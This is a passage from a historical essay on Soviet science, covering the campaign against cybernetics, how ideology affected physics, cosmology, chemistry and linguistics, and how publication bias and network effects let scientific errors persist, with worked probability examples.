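About ten such publications appeared, and only Materialist quoted Wiener's book directly. The harshest official condemnation came in 1954, more than a year after Stalin's death, when the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience". According to the entry, the people instigating a new world war were using it in their "dirty, practical affairs".

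The author of that entry is uncertain. Krushanov's *Towards the history of cybernetics in the USSR* (2021) repeats a story from an unnamed source that it was Ekaterina Shkabara, deputy to the designer of the first Soviet computer. The story is unconfirmed but not absurd. The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* describes how Shkabara and other computer builders denounced Wiener in print while praising their own work, which used his ideas.

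Stalin's role is also unclear. Yuri Zhdanov, the Central Committee's head of science, later recalled that Stalin "never opposed cybernetics" and did all he could to advance computing. Zhdanov was well placed to know, but he had also been Stalin's son-in-law and had his own record to defend. Peters finds no direct evidence that Stalin took part in the condemnation, but suspects that he disliked cybernetics, as he disliked every science he considered imperialist.

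Shilov (2014), in *Reefs of Myths*, rejects the view that the campaign grew out of a misunderstanding. He doubts that Agapov's article mattered much and dates the campaign from Yaroshevsky's 1952 article, which he regards as a "strict directive to action" from the party's central ideological organs. Krushanov doubts that philosophers ran a campaign at all. He argues that nobody was in a position to order one in 1953, with Stalin dead and his heirs fighting over the succession, and suggests that the new editor of *Voprosy filosofii* simply wanted to mark his arrival. Krushanov works at the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow and concludes that his profession has nothing to apologise for, so his account should be treated with some caution. But the attacks were few, and no decree or mass dismissal followed them, which fits an improvised campaign better than a planned one.

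Shilov may still be right about the effect. An editor in 1952 could not tell whether an article in a central newspaper had been ordered, and it was safer to assume that it had, because nobody got into trouble for criticizing an American too harshly.

### Computing under other names

The Soviet military needed computers throughout the campaign. In January 1950, the month of the *Time* cover, the government secretly ordered two rival teams, one at the Academy of Sciences under Sergei Lebedev and the other at the Ministry of Machine-Building, to build large electronic machines. In December 1951 Lebedev's small group in Kiev also finished the MESM, the first computer in continental Europe that stored its own program, and mathematicians from Moscow soon travelled there to do calculations for nuclear weapons and missiles.

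*‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001) shows how Soviet scientists protected their computing research by dividing Western theories into an objective core, which they kept, and an ideological shell, which they let critics destroy. In a secret 1952 report, Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh called comparisons between computers and brains "totally absurd" and asked for urgent help, since the Americans had 11 large computers running and 10 more under construction, while the Soviet Union was still building its first three.

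They also changed their vocabulary. Computer "memory" became "storage", and "information" became "data". The Russian editor of Shannon's founding paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, renamed it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission". In his preface he called cybernetics a pseudoscience and then recommended Shannon's results for their great scientific and practical importance. With prefaces like this one, most Western technical books on computing reached Soviet readers in translation within two years, while Wiener's took ten.

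### The book in the secret library

In 1952 Anatoly Kitov, a young army engineer, was studying the military uses of computers at the bureau that was building the ministry's machine. He read the copy of *Cybernetics* in the bureau's secret library and decided that cybernetics was "a serious, important science". He persuaded his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, and drafted an article in the library. The two then visited Sergei Sobolev, the chief mathematician of the nuclear weapons programme, at his country house. Sobolev agreed to add his name, which probably helped the article more than his writing could have. Flores (2022), in *Soviet Cybernetics*, treats Kitov as the main author, and nobody knows how much Sobolev wrote.

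According to Peters, Kitov and Lyapunov took the article to *Voprosy filosofii* that same year. The editors agreed to print it if the party gave permission. They may have wanted a debate, or they may have expected a refusal that they could blame on someone else. Officials at the Central Committee's science department accepted that the attitude to cybernetics had to change, but said it couldn't change at once and asked for some public lectures first. This is good evidence for part of Shilov's case, that whatever the origin of the condemnation, the party's staff now treated it as an official position that only they could alter. Kitov, Lyapunov and their allies spent the next two years lecturing, and meanwhile the journal published Materialist.

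The article finally appeared in the summer of 1955, alongside a second one by the philosopher Ernst Kolman. The two defences worked quite differently.

Kitov, Lyapunov and Sobolev avoided philosophy as far as they could. They described cybernetics as a group of technical theories about information, computers and automatic control, and used the word "theory" six times in defining it. They quoted Wiener only once, choosing a remark that critics had taken as proof of his idealism: "Information is information, not matter or energy." Wiener's next sentence was that a materialism which does not admit this cannot survive today, and the three mathematicians presented him as a materialist with advice for other materialists. They turned to politics only at the end, suggesting that foreigners might have encouraged the attacks on cybernetics to slow down Soviet science.

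Kolman defended cybernetics with the same kind of ideological argument its critics used. He had opposed Kolmogorov's defence of Mendel in 1940 and had a long record of denouncing mathematicians, though he had also spent time in a labour camp after the war for straying from the party line. He quoted the Marxist classics and accused the opponents of cybernetics of errors that Marx and Lenin had already condemned. He also gave the field a largely Russian ancestry that included only two people west of Berlin, one of them a Russian émigré. In a 1954 lecture he had argued more shrewdly that the Americans were spending enormous sums on institutes and congresses for cybernetics, which would be odd if they only wanted to discredit Pavlov, since there were cheaper ways to do that.

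Both articles gave the party reasons to change its own mind, but neither established anyone's right to contradict it. The articles also benefited from Stalin's death, which had weakened the ideologists, and from the hydrogen bomb test of August 1953, which had raised the scientists' standing.

Admiral Aksel Berg, a radar specialist who became deputy minister of defence in 1953, argued for cybernetics inside the government. Kitov wrote him a report on Western computing, and the ministry soon set up three computing centres. In secret reports, Berg blamed the Soviet lag largely on the suppression of cybernetics. In 1956 a small Soviet delegation to the first international congress on cybernetics reported that the country was behind.

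Cybernetics then gained acceptance quickly. Two of Wiener's books came out in Russian in 1958, and Lyapunov started a journal, *Problems of Cybernetics*. In 1959 the Academy created a Council on Cybernetics with Berg as chairman and Lyapunov as his deputy. When Wiener lectured in Moscow in 1960, scientists filled the aisles and stairs of the hall, and journals including *Voprosy filosofii* sought to interview him. The party endorsed cybernetics in its 1961 programme, and the popular press began to call computers "machines of communism".

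### Shelter, then fashion

Once the party approved of cybernetics, scientists in fields that were still under suspicion could work under its name. Genetics became "biological cybernetics", and a geneticist could discuss heredity as the transmission of coded information while Lysenko still had Khrushchev's support. Physiologists who wanted to go beyond the official version of Pavlov adopted "physiological cybernetics" and compared the brain to an information processor. Structural linguistics, which analyses a language as a system of contrasting elements, became "cybernetic linguistics", and mathematical economics also came under cybernetics. The council gave these groups sections, projects and a claim on funding.

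Breeders had earlier protected genetics by crediting their wheat to Michurin, which gave his followers successes they had not earned. Research labeled as cybernetics gave Lysenko no such credit. But the label was so broad that it revealed little about the research it covered. In 1958 Kitov, Lyapunov and Sobolev already listed four different definitions of the field. In 1962 a conference of about 1,000 specialists settled on the "purposeful control of complex dynamic systems", a definition that would include most of engineering and much of government.

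The council coordinated 170 projects at 29 institutions in 1962 and 500 projects at 150 institutions by 1967. It had sections for chemistry, transport and law, and Berg wanted it to cover "practically all of Soviet science". One member complained to Lyapunov that the council produced almost no results and that Berg "only demands paperwork". Lyapunov gradually withdrew. Igor Poletaev, an information theorist, protested in print in 1964 that cybernetics was turning into a science of all sciences and losing its subject. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, who had found shelter in the field, used "cybernetics" as his private word for a muddle, such as putting a letter in the wrong envelope.

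Ambitious scientists now used the word "cybernetics" because officials liked it, much as ambitious critics had once attacked it. Gerovitch's history, *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, follows the field from its condemnation as a pseudoscience to a reform movement and then to a shallow fashion by the end of the 1960s. By the 1970s, Peters writes, little held it together apart from the name and an interest in computer modelling. Several scientists the field had sheltered emigrated. In the 1980s "informatics" replaced it.

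The slogans also misled people abroad. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that the "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" could give Moscow a tremendous advantage by 1970. American analysts had wrongly taken the enthusiasm of scientists and journalists as evidence of a working government programme, much as Soviet editors had once wrongly assumed that Agapov spoke for the party. The administration set up a panel of experts, and after the Cuban missile crisis it concluded that the threat was not urgent.

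### What did the delay cost?

The Soviet lag in computers began before the campaign. In September 1950, four months after Agapov's article, the mathematician Mikhail Lavrentyev told the staff of Moscow's new computing institute that they were 10 to 15 years behind the Americans. He was exaggerating, since electronic computers had existed for only about five years, but the campaign was too recent to explain the gap. T-invariant's *How the USSR missed the IT revolution* (2023) also traces the lag to the beginning of the industry. The campaign did not stop Soviet engineers from building good machines, and an improved version of the Academy's computer was for a time the fastest in Europe.

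The campaign did more damage to ideas about what computers were for. To stay safe, Soviet specialists presented the computer as a giant calculator and kept away from models of living things and societies. At the Energy Institute in Moscow, where a copy of Wiener's book was circulating, the engineer Nikolai Matiukhin argued in 1954 that a socialist country, more than any other, ought to use computers for economic planning. Matiukhin went into air defence, and work on computerised planning began only in the late 1950s, when American businesses were already using computers to process their records.

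Even here, ideology was one of several obstacles, and Gerovitch thinks secrecy was a more effective one. In 1949 a Moscow lecturer submitted the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers, compiled entirely from published sources. Censors held it up for two years, and then the ministry in charge of computers insisted that it be published only as a classified book. The ministry may have used secrecy to hamper its rival, the Academy. In 1955 an Academy engineer complained that his institute knew more about foreign research than about the ministry's. The government first publicly admitted to having high-speed digital computers that October, at a conference in West Germany.

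Computers were also scarce, and freedom to discuss Wiener would not have changed that. In 1955 a commission recommended that at least a fifth of the time on the Academy's own machines go to unclassified science, but its members all worked on defence and largely ignored the advice. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko, who had used one of these machines in the 1950s, remembered that the nuclear designers had it by day and the rocket designers by night, which left perhaps five minutes for the astronomers.

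Berg's claim that the suppression of cybernetics was mainly to blame therefore looks too strong, and he had a reason to make it, since he was asking for money and a new organisation. A fair guess is that the Soviet Union lost about five years of open discussion and some years of work on civilian uses because of the campaign, though no one can know what would have happened without it.

Soviet computing fell further behind in the late 1960s and 1970s, when cybernetics had the party's full support, and industry turned to copying the American IBM 360. This is the best reason to doubt that ideology explains most of the lag. Peters follows the historian Loren Graham in blaming social and economic barriers. When the government computerised economic management in the 1970s, each industrial ministry built its own system, incompatible with the others, because none wanted to share its data or its power.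 Lower officials still sent in figures that made them look good. The economy generated about 4 billion documents a year in the early 1970s and some 800 billion, or 3,000 for every citizen, by the mid-1980s. By then, a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start making an ordinary flat iron.

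## Why did doctrine ruin some Soviet sciences and spare others?

While Lysenko's followers ran Soviet biology, Soviet physicists and mathematicians were among the best in the world. Pavel Cherenkov, Igor Tamm and Ilya Frank won the 1958 Nobel Prize in physics for discovering and explaining the blue glow that very fast particles give off in water. Cherenkov had found it in 1934 while working under Sergei Vavilov. Physicists were not safer than geneticists. In 1938 the police shot the theorist Matvei Bronstein, and the charges against him included opposing the use of dialectical materialism in science. *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism* (Kragh, 2012) uses the historian Alexei Kojevnikov's name for this puzzle, the "main paradox of Soviet science".

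The party counted five ideological victories in scholarship between 1947 and 1951: in philosophy, biology, linguistics, physiology and political economy. Kojevnikov (2000), in *Games of Stalinist Democracy*, argues that people abroad remember only the biology case because it was the most scandalous. The damage from the other four was less obvious, and one did some good. Scholars also held dozens of smaller disputes, some over a single textbook.

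| Field | Claim that doctrine favoured | Main event | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heredity | Organisms pass on characters they acquire | VASKhNIL session, 1948 | Genetics largely stopped; partial revival from the mid-1950s |
| Cell biology | Cells can form from matter that has no cells | Academy session, 1950 | A false theory held official favour for several years |
| Physiology | Pavlov's teaching, in one approved version | Joint academy session, 1950 | Some physiologists lost their institutes; the field narrowed |
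| Linguistics | Language follows social class, until Stalin rejected this | Debate in *Pravda*, 1950 | Return to ordinary comparative linguistics |
| Chemistry | A molecule has one real structure | Conferences, 1950 and 1951 | Mild and brief |
| Cosmology | The universe is infinite and eternal | Speech in 1947, meeting in 1948 | Almost no models of the whole universe until about 1960 |
| Physics | No settled claim | Conference planned for 1949, never held | Slight |

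### The physics conference that never met

Modern physics looked like an easier target for party philosophers than genetics did. In Einstein's theory of relativity, the length of an object and the time between two events depend on the observer's motion. Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg read quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and particles, as an account of what an observer can find out about a particle, not of the particle itself. Lenin had already accused an earlier generation of physicists of "physical idealism", meaning that they denied the existence of an objective world apart from our sensations.

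But much of the pressure for a purge came from other physicists. Moscow University's physicists resented the Academy of Sciences, which had more prestige and controlled the journals. By the late 1940s, none of them was a full member of the Academy. In 1944 they had refused to elect Tamm to the chair of theoretical physics that he had created. *President of Stalin's Academy* (Kojevnikov, 1996) uses the archives to trace what they did after August 1948. The ministry of higher education drafted a request for a national conference on idealism in the teaching of physics. Sergei Vavilov also signed it, but first he added that the Academy would take part. He had just watched Lysenko win by holding the vote in an academy that Lysenko controlled.

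The organisers of the physics conference held 41 long sessions, agreed on quotas for 600 delegates, vetted the speeches and drafted a resolution. In it they accused Lev Landau and Abram Joffe of grovelling to the West, and Pyotr Kapitsa of "cosmopolitanism", or disloyalty to Soviet culture. Most of the people whom the press accused of cosmopolitanism in early 1949 were Jewish. The resolution also included a request for more graduate students and more research money for the universities, but no proposal to ban relativity or quantum mechanics. Kojevnikov concludes that the conference would have reshuffled the leading posts in physics.

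The conference due to open on 21 March 1949 never took place. Physicists have long explained this with a story about Lavrenty Beria, the former police chief who supervised the bomb programme. In the story, Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, told Beria that there would be no bomb without relativity and quantum mechanics, and Stalin called the meeting off. A review of David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* has Stalin telling Beria, "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later." *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics* (Pescali, 2017) repeats the story, along with Landau's joke that the physicists' survival was the first successful case of nuclear deterrence. This explanation predates any archival evidence. Within months of the August session, *Time* reported that the Soviet government had until then left its physicists alone because it needed them for the bomb.

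Kojevnikov found no document that supports the story. Kurchatov had not yet tested a bomb and was in no position to make demands, and nobody could safely tell the leadership that correct philosophy would harm correct physics. The surviving papers suggest a quieter ending. On 2 April the minister asked for a new date in May. Dmitry Shepilov, the party's head of propaganda, forwarded the request with a note that the meeting was badly prepared and should be postponed, but he named no date. The Central Committee's Secretariat approved his wording on 9 April, apparently without much discussion. Vavilov, who had not signed the new request, seems to have been at the Secretariat's session to report on something else.

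*The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin, 1999) argues that physicists used their work on the bomb to save their field from the fate of biology. The clearest evidence comes from 1952. That June, the philosopher Aleksandr Maximov wrote in the navy's newspaper that Einstein's views contradicted the foundations of natural science. Leading nuclear physicists then sent Beria a secret letter, according to *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union* (Pechenkin, 2025). The main philosophical journal printed Maximov's next paper only with a long article ahead of it by the theorist Vladimir Fock on the "ignorant criticism" of physics, and Maximov published little of note afterward.

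By 1952 the physicists had built a working bomb and could complain to the man in charge of the programme. They had less to bargain with in 1949, and that year's conference may have failed mainly because Vavilov and Shepilov knew how to stall a committee. Still, everyone on the Secretariat knew the state wanted a bomb from its physicists, so the project could have helped them even if Kurchatov said nothing.

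### Chemistry and cosmology

The quarrel in chemistry was about molecules such as benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms. Chemists can draw its bonds in two ways, both with single and double bonds alternating round the ring, but neither drawing fits the real molecule. In the theory of resonance, which the American chemist Linus Pauling developed in the 1930s, the molecule's state is roughly a weighted sum of the two, ψ = c₁ψ₁ + c₂ψ₂, which has a lower energy than either part. Experiments show that benzene is indeed more stable than either drawing implies. Adding hydrogen to one double bond in a similar ring releases about 120 kilojoules per mole, so three such bonds should release about 360, but benzene releases only about 208.

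In 1949 two young chemists at Moscow University, V. M. Tatevskii and M. I. Shakhparonov, objected that resonance theory was idealist because it built a real molecule out of imaginary ones. G. V. Chelintsev, a capable organic chemist at a military academy, attacked it for reducing chemistry to physics and offered his own account of chemical structure. A national conference considered the dispute in June 1951. According to Pechenkin, the critics gained nothing from it. Supporters of resonance lost part-time jobs, and for a while the leading journals did not print their articles. Aleksandr Nesmeyanov, Vavilov's successor as president of the Academy, worked to limit the damage. In 1973 two researchers at Nesmeyanov's institute used quantum chemistry to predict that 60 carbon atoms could form a hollow cage, 12 years before anyone observed one.

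Doctrine did more harm in cosmology, though nobody formally banned the subject. The conflict began with Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, and his response to the second law of thermodynamics. Under this law, the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of an isolated system never falls. If the whole universe obeys the law and has always existed, it should long ago have reached a dead, uniform state. It hasn't, so either it had a beginning or the law does not apply to it as a whole. Engels rejected a beginning because he thought it implied a God, and Soviet philosophers turned his view into a rule that the universe is infinite and eternal.

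By the 1930s most astronomers thought the universe was expanding, because light from distant galaxies is stretched towards the red. In one version of the theory, the expansion began from an extremely dense state a finite time ago. In June 1947 Andrei Zhdanov, the party's chief ideologist, called this a "fairy tale" of creation from nothing. Astronomers and physicists who met in Leningrad in December 1948 resolved to fight the theory. Pope Pius XII made matters worse in 1951 by citing it as evidence for a Creator.

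Soviet astronomers also rejected the steady-state universe proposed by British physicists. It was infinite and had no beginning or end, so it should have been acceptable under Soviet doctrine, but they objected that it required new matter to appear continually out of nothing. They also ignored Alexander Friedmann, who in 1922 had been the first to derive an expanding universe from Einstein's equations, even though he was a Soviet scientist. Most of them left the subject. Kragh reports that between 1934 and 1958 no Soviet scientist published a model of the universe as a whole of the kind that Western cosmologists were debating. They wrote instead about the "metagalaxy", the part of the universe that telescopes can see, whose expansion did not conflict with doctrine.

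### Physiology, cells and language

The 1950 session on physiology was mostly a struggle over control of institutes, not a disagreement about physiology. Ivan Pavlov, who had shown that dogs learn to salivate at a signal, died in 1936, and his pupil Leon Orbeli inherited most of his institutes. Other pupils wanted a share. Yuri Zhdanov, who had learned from his humiliation by Lysenko, spent about a year preparing the meeting and got Stalin's approval in advance. Speakers competed over who was most faithful to Pavlov, although his teaching was not part of Marxism-Leninism. When Orbeli protested at the accusing tone, the audience grew angrier, and he had to give a humbler speech at the end. The session ended his monopoly, but a new one replaced it.

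In the same year the Academy honoured Olga Lepeshinskaia, an old Bolshevik in her late seventies. Biologists had held since the 1850s that every cell comes from another cell, but Lepeshinskaia claimed to have watched cells form out of living matter without cellular structure. Her claim offered no benefit to farming or industry. Gevork Boshian, a microbiologist whom officials also praised, claimed that viruses turn into bacteria and back again.

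Nikolai Marr, a gifted specialist in the languages of the Caucasus, broke with ordinary historical linguistics in 1923. Linguists normally trace related languages back to a common ancestor, but Marr thought that languages began as many and were merging into one, passing through stages that matched the development of society. His school took over the field around 1930 and declared his theory the Marxist one. After August 1948 his followers copied Lysenko's session, even the titles of the speeches, and by 1949 they had forced most of their opponents to recant.

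Marr's followers had not reached one opponent, Arnold Chikobava, whom the Georgian party leaders protected in Tbilisi. In April 1950 the leaders brought him to see Stalin, who asked him to write down his views. *Pravda* printed Chikobava's article on 9 May and for several weeks ran articles for and against Marr in equal measure. Then Stalin published his own, which denied that language has anything to do with class and accused Marr's school of suppressing criticism. The leading Marrists lost their administrative posts but stayed on as scholars.

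### What decided the outcome?

Marxist philosophy, which historians once tended to blame, explains what happened to cosmology much better than what happened to genetics, physics or linguistics. Lenin had written a book partly against idealism in physics and nothing comparable about heredity, yet physics survived and genetics was suppressed. Marr's linguistics was the most openly Marxist theory in its field, and it was rejected. In cosmology, a rule taken from Engels excluded both of the leading Western theories, and no rival group of Soviet cosmologists stood to gain from this.

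The philosophy was also open to interpretation. Sergei Vavilov told a meeting for Stalin's seventieth birthday that a science's *partiinost'*, its loyalty to the party's cause, expresses its correctness. As Kojevnikov points out, this can mean that a correct theory is automatically loyal or that a loyal theory is automatically correct. Vavilov also liked to quote Lenin's distinction between the special problems of physics, which belonged to experts, and their philosophical interpretation, on which philosophers had a say. Physicists could use this distinction to keep philosophers away from their equations. Geneticists had no such defence, because Lysenko's doctrine was itself a claim about what happens when someone grows a plant. Doctrine seems to do the most damage where researchers' daily work depends on the disputed claim, so that they can't limit their agreement with the doctrine to a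 preface.

David Joravsky, an American historian of the Lysenko affair, put more weight on the farm crisis and the leadership's desire for quick results. These pressures explain Lysenko's rise well, but not the attacks on resonance theory or the theory of an expanding universe. Urgency also doesn't always favour bad science. Stalin wanted the atomic bomb at least as badly as he wanted wheat, but officials could judge Kurchatov's work by whether the bomb exploded, while they relied on Lysenko's own reports to judge his.

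Borinskaya and colleagues also point to the Cold War, which made anyone who sided with Western colleagues suspect. In 1947 the government accused two medical researchers, Nina Kliueva and Grigory Roskin, of giving away state secrets because they had tried to publish a book in America. The Cold War explains the timing of the campaigns and much of their language, but not the rise of Lysenko, which came a decade earlier. And in 1950, at the height of the confrontation, Stalin brought Soviet linguistics back into line with Western scholarship. Rivalry with the West also led the state to fund physics, and a decree of March 1946 raised research spending along with scientists' salaries and privileges.

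Stalin's convictions predict the results best in the fields where he took a side. He believed that organisms inherit acquired traits, and the state suppressed genetics. He rejected the idea that each class has its own language, so Marr's school of linguistics lost its official standing. He took no public position on the dispute over benzene's structure, and neither side won outright. But his views don't explain how these questions reached him, or why Khrushchev supported Lysenko for a decade after Stalin's death.

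The historians Nikolai Krementsov and Alexei Kojevnikov focus instead on how scientists learned to recast their rivalries in the party's language and appeal to politicians for support. According to Kojevnikov, they borrowed the party's rules for internal disputes. In a *diskussiia*, people could disagree in public about a question the authorities had not yet settled. In "criticism and self-criticism", subordinates attacked their boss in front of a higher official, and the boss could not defend himself. Once a party congress had voted, the losing side had to stop arguing.

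Lysenko handled these rules better than his opponents did. Because he could not complain about criticism from below, he presented himself in his 1948 appeal to Stalin as the victim of an official above him, Yuri Zhdanov. He then ran the August session like a party congress. When Zhukovskii asked for another free discussion, one of Lysenko's allies replied that the discussion had ended years earlier and that the geneticists were now a faction. Kojevnikov thinks Lysenko could announce the Central Committee's approval only at the end because he first had to show he could control the hall.

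This account suits physics, physiology and chemistry, where people fought over institutes and posts and the results varied with their skill. It explains cosmology less well, and it is flexible enough to fit almost any result after the fact. Its language of games can also make Lysenko and Rapoport sound like players of equal standing. Kojevnikov responded to this kind of worry in *Toward a Post-Cold War Historiography* (1998), a reply to Joravsky. He wrote that he was deferring moral judgement, not denying it, because he first had to work out what roles people were expected to play.

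Patronage best explains how a quarrel started, and Stalin's convictions best explain who won once it reached him. This suggests that a state can ruin a science without having a coherent doctrine about it. It needs someone whose ruling ends the argument, and scientists who stand to gain by appealing to him. Such a ruling could also end an error abruptly, as when Stalin rejected Marr's theory of language, but linguists then had to treat Stalin's article as the new authority.

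### Physicists who found the philosophy useful

Loren Graham has argued that for some Soviet scientists dialectical materialism was more than something they had to quote. Dmitry Blokhintsev, a physicist in the nuclear programme, is a good test of this claim. The first edition of his textbook on quantum mechanics followed Heisenberg, treating the wave function ψ as a record of what we know about a system. In the 1949 edition he took ψ to describe a large collection of identically prepared systems, which exists whether or not anyone is looking. Both readings give the same probability, |ψ|², of finding a particle at a given place, so the change did not affect his experimental predictions. Some Western physicists have held a similar view for reasons unrelated to Marx.

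The date makes it hard to tell whether Blokhintsev acted from conviction or prudence, but he was still working on the philosophy of quantum mechanics in the 1960s, when he relied mainly on scientific arguments. He also used philosophy against a colleague. When Fock criticised his interpretation in 1952, Blokhintsev replied that Fock's position was close to idealism, a dangerous accusation at the time.

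The astrophysicist Victor Ambartsumian did important work on how stars form and objected that Western cosmologists extrapolated too far from the galaxies they could see. At a congress in Vienna in 1968, where he was under less pressure to praise dialectical materialism, he said it had helped him and many other scientists think through problems. Kragh thinks that Ambartsumian's doubts about cosmology agreed with the philosophy but did not come from it, and notes that most Soviet physicists and astronomers did not take his cosmological ideas very seriously. The philosophy may well have given him a useful distrust of sweeping models. But in 1950, a colleague who disagreed with him could not have argued freely for a universe with a beginning.

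### Refuges

Scientists in trouble could sometimes move to an institute with a stronger patron. Sergei Vavilov's physics institute at the Academy, the largest in the country, took in Tamm and other physicists who had fallen out with Moscow University. The bomb programme sheltered a few biologists because it needed research on how radiation affects living things. From 1947 Timofeev-Ressovsky, who was still serving a prison sentence, did this research in a secret laboratory in the Urals.

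After leading physicists joined the 1955 letter against Lysenko, physics institutes in the Academy of Sciences opened genetics laboratories in 1956 and 1957. Radiation causes mutations, so the Soviet Union, as a nuclear power, had a practical reason to study heredity. The Academy also founded an Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, about 2,800 kilometres from Moscow.

Soviet cosmology revived largely through one person, Yakov Zel'dovich, a chief designer of Soviet nuclear weapons who turned to astrophysics around 1960. He wrote in 1962 that the universe had probably expanded from an extremely dense state, and he ignored the philosophers. The main Soviet astronomy journal published no cosmology papers from 1957 to 1959, but it averaged seven per volume in the 1960s.

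These refuges depended on their patrons. In 1950, as government policy turned against Jews, Joffe had to give up the Leningrad institute he had founded. The refuges also did more for researchers than for students. Leningrad University resumed lectures on genetics in 1955, but Lysenko's followers still headed departments in the agricultural colleges after 1964 and kept training new supporters.

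## What lets a scientific error persist?

Scientists can hold on to a mistake for decades without any pressure from a government. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had drifted apart from a single landmass. Most geologists rejected the idea for about fifty years. They rightly objected that the forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent, but they had no good explanation for the matching rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. A few geologists kept defending him, including Alexander du Toit in South Africa and Arthur Holmes, who put drift into a widely used British textbook in 1944. In the 1960s geophysicists mapping the ocean floor found magnetic stripes that ran in mirror image on either side of the mid-ocean ridges, as expected if new sea floor forms there and spreads outwards. Most geologists then changed their minds within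 a few years.

In the 1980s doctors commonly gave heart patients drugs to suppress arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats, because people with arrhythmias were more likely to die, but the drugs themselves killed patients. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, trace the idea to the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown, who proposed it in 1979 but warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group judged a drug by whether patients survived. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged it by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less. Drug companies funded this second kind of research, and it slowly became the normal method. In 1989 cardiologists reported a randomized trial comparing the drugs with a placebo. The drugs killed one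 patient for every 29 treated, according to Sensible Medicine's *Publication Bias and Therapeutic Fashion*. One estimate puts the total deaths in the tens of thousands or higher.

Nobody in either case had the power to forbid the right answer, so the two help separate the ordinary causes of lasting error from those that Soviet politics added.

### Slow feedback and missing failures

Both errors lasted partly because good evidence was hard to get. Continents move a few centimetres a year, which nobody could measure directly until the 1980s. A cardiologist who treated 29 patients caused about one extra death on average, but could not have known which death it was because the patients were already at risk of dying from heart disease. Wheat breeders get one harvest a year, and the weather can change the yield by more than a new technique does.

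Unpublished results make noisy evidence much worse. In 1980 British doctors gave one of the heart drugs, lorcainide, to about half of a group of 95 patients and a placebo to the rest. Nine patients died on the drug and one on the placebo. The doctors attributed the difference to chance, and the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons. The results were not published until 1993, four years after the large trial.

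Suppose a ministry has 100 farms try a useless technique. Yields vary anyway, so by luck 50 farms gain and 50 lose. All 50 managers whose farms gained report their results, but only 5 of the others do. An official in the capital then has 55 reports, 50 of them good, much as Lysenko's questionnaires would have produced. The official compares two claims, that yields rise on 80% of farms that use the technique and that they rise on only 50%, as they would by luck alone.

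A reported gain is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely under the 80% claim as under the 50% claim, and a reported loss is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as likely. Multiplying these factors over the 55 reports gives

1.6⁵⁰ × 0.4⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸.

Taken at face value, the reports favour the false claim by about 160 million to 1. An official who accepts them, and who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the claim, should now put the odds at more than 100,000 to 1 in its favour.

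The official may instead know that managers report only a tenth of losses. If 80% of farms gain, every 100 farms would send the capital about 80 reports of gains and 2 of losses, so 97.6% of the reports would be good. If the technique does nothing, they would send about 50 reports of gains and 5 of losses, so 90.9% would be good. A good report is therefore only 0.976/0.909 = 1.07 times as likely under the 80% claim, and a bad one is 0.27 times as likely. Together, the same 55 reports are about 21 times as likely if the technique does nothing as they are under the 80% claim.

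| What the official assumes or knows | Odds on "80% gain" against "50% gain" |
|---|---|
| Managers report every loss | 160 million to 1 for |
| Managers report half of losses | 7,000 to 1 for |
| Managers report a tenth of losses | 21 to 1 against |
| All 100 results | 5 billion to 1 against |

An official can therefore suspect that losses are underreported and still be misled. If he thinks half of them go unreported, he still ends up confident in a useless technique. The reports count as evidence against it only if he believes that managers report fewer than about one loss in five. Knowing how many farms tried the technique would help him more. If he knows that 100 did, and that every manager whose farm gained reported it, he can infer that the 45 silent farms lost, and the evidence is as strong as if everyone had reported.

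Real odds would be less extreme, because neighbouring farms share the same weather and so aren't independent tests. But nobody in the example has to lie. An analyst, human or AI, can cause the same distortion by trying many analyses of one dataset and reporting only the favourable ones.

### How a community can settle on the wrong answer

A group of careful scientists can settle on the wrong answer even when everyone reports everything. The philosopher Kevin Zollman illustrates this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* with four medical researchers considering a new treatment. They put the chance that it is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on whichever treatment seems better to them, so only the last two test the new one.

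The new treatment really is better, but both trials go badly. Each gives a result that had a 40% chance if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so the chance of two such results was 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. All four researchers hear both results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, multiplying their odds by 0.4/0.6 for each result. The most optimistic one started with odds of 66 to 34, or 1.94. Two bad results reduce this to 1.94 × (2/3)² = 0.86, a probability of 46%. All four now think the new treatment is probably worse, so nobody tests it again. Further work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, so their error is never corrected.

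If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's trial, she would have been 56% confident and would have run another. Zollman then simulated larger groups, 10,000 times each. Groups where everyone heard every result reached the truth faster, but less often, than groups arranged in a ring, where each member heard only from two neighbours. In a ring, results that are misleading by chance spread slowly, so somebody keeps testing.

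Zollman's result is not an argument for the Soviet Union's isolation from foreign science. News still travels round his ring, only more slowly, whereas Soviet biologists after 1948 could not act on what they heard. Later work has also found that having fewer connections helps only when the problem is hard, and can be a disadvantage when somebody is trying to mislead.

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, added policy makers and a propagandist to the model. The policy makers run no trials and learn from scientists. The propagandist shows them genuine results, but only those that happen to favour the worse option. This work was inspired by the American tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers.

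One setting of the model is simple enough to work out by hand:

1. The old treatment works half the time. The new one works 55% of the time, but the policy makers know only that its rate is either 55% or 45%.
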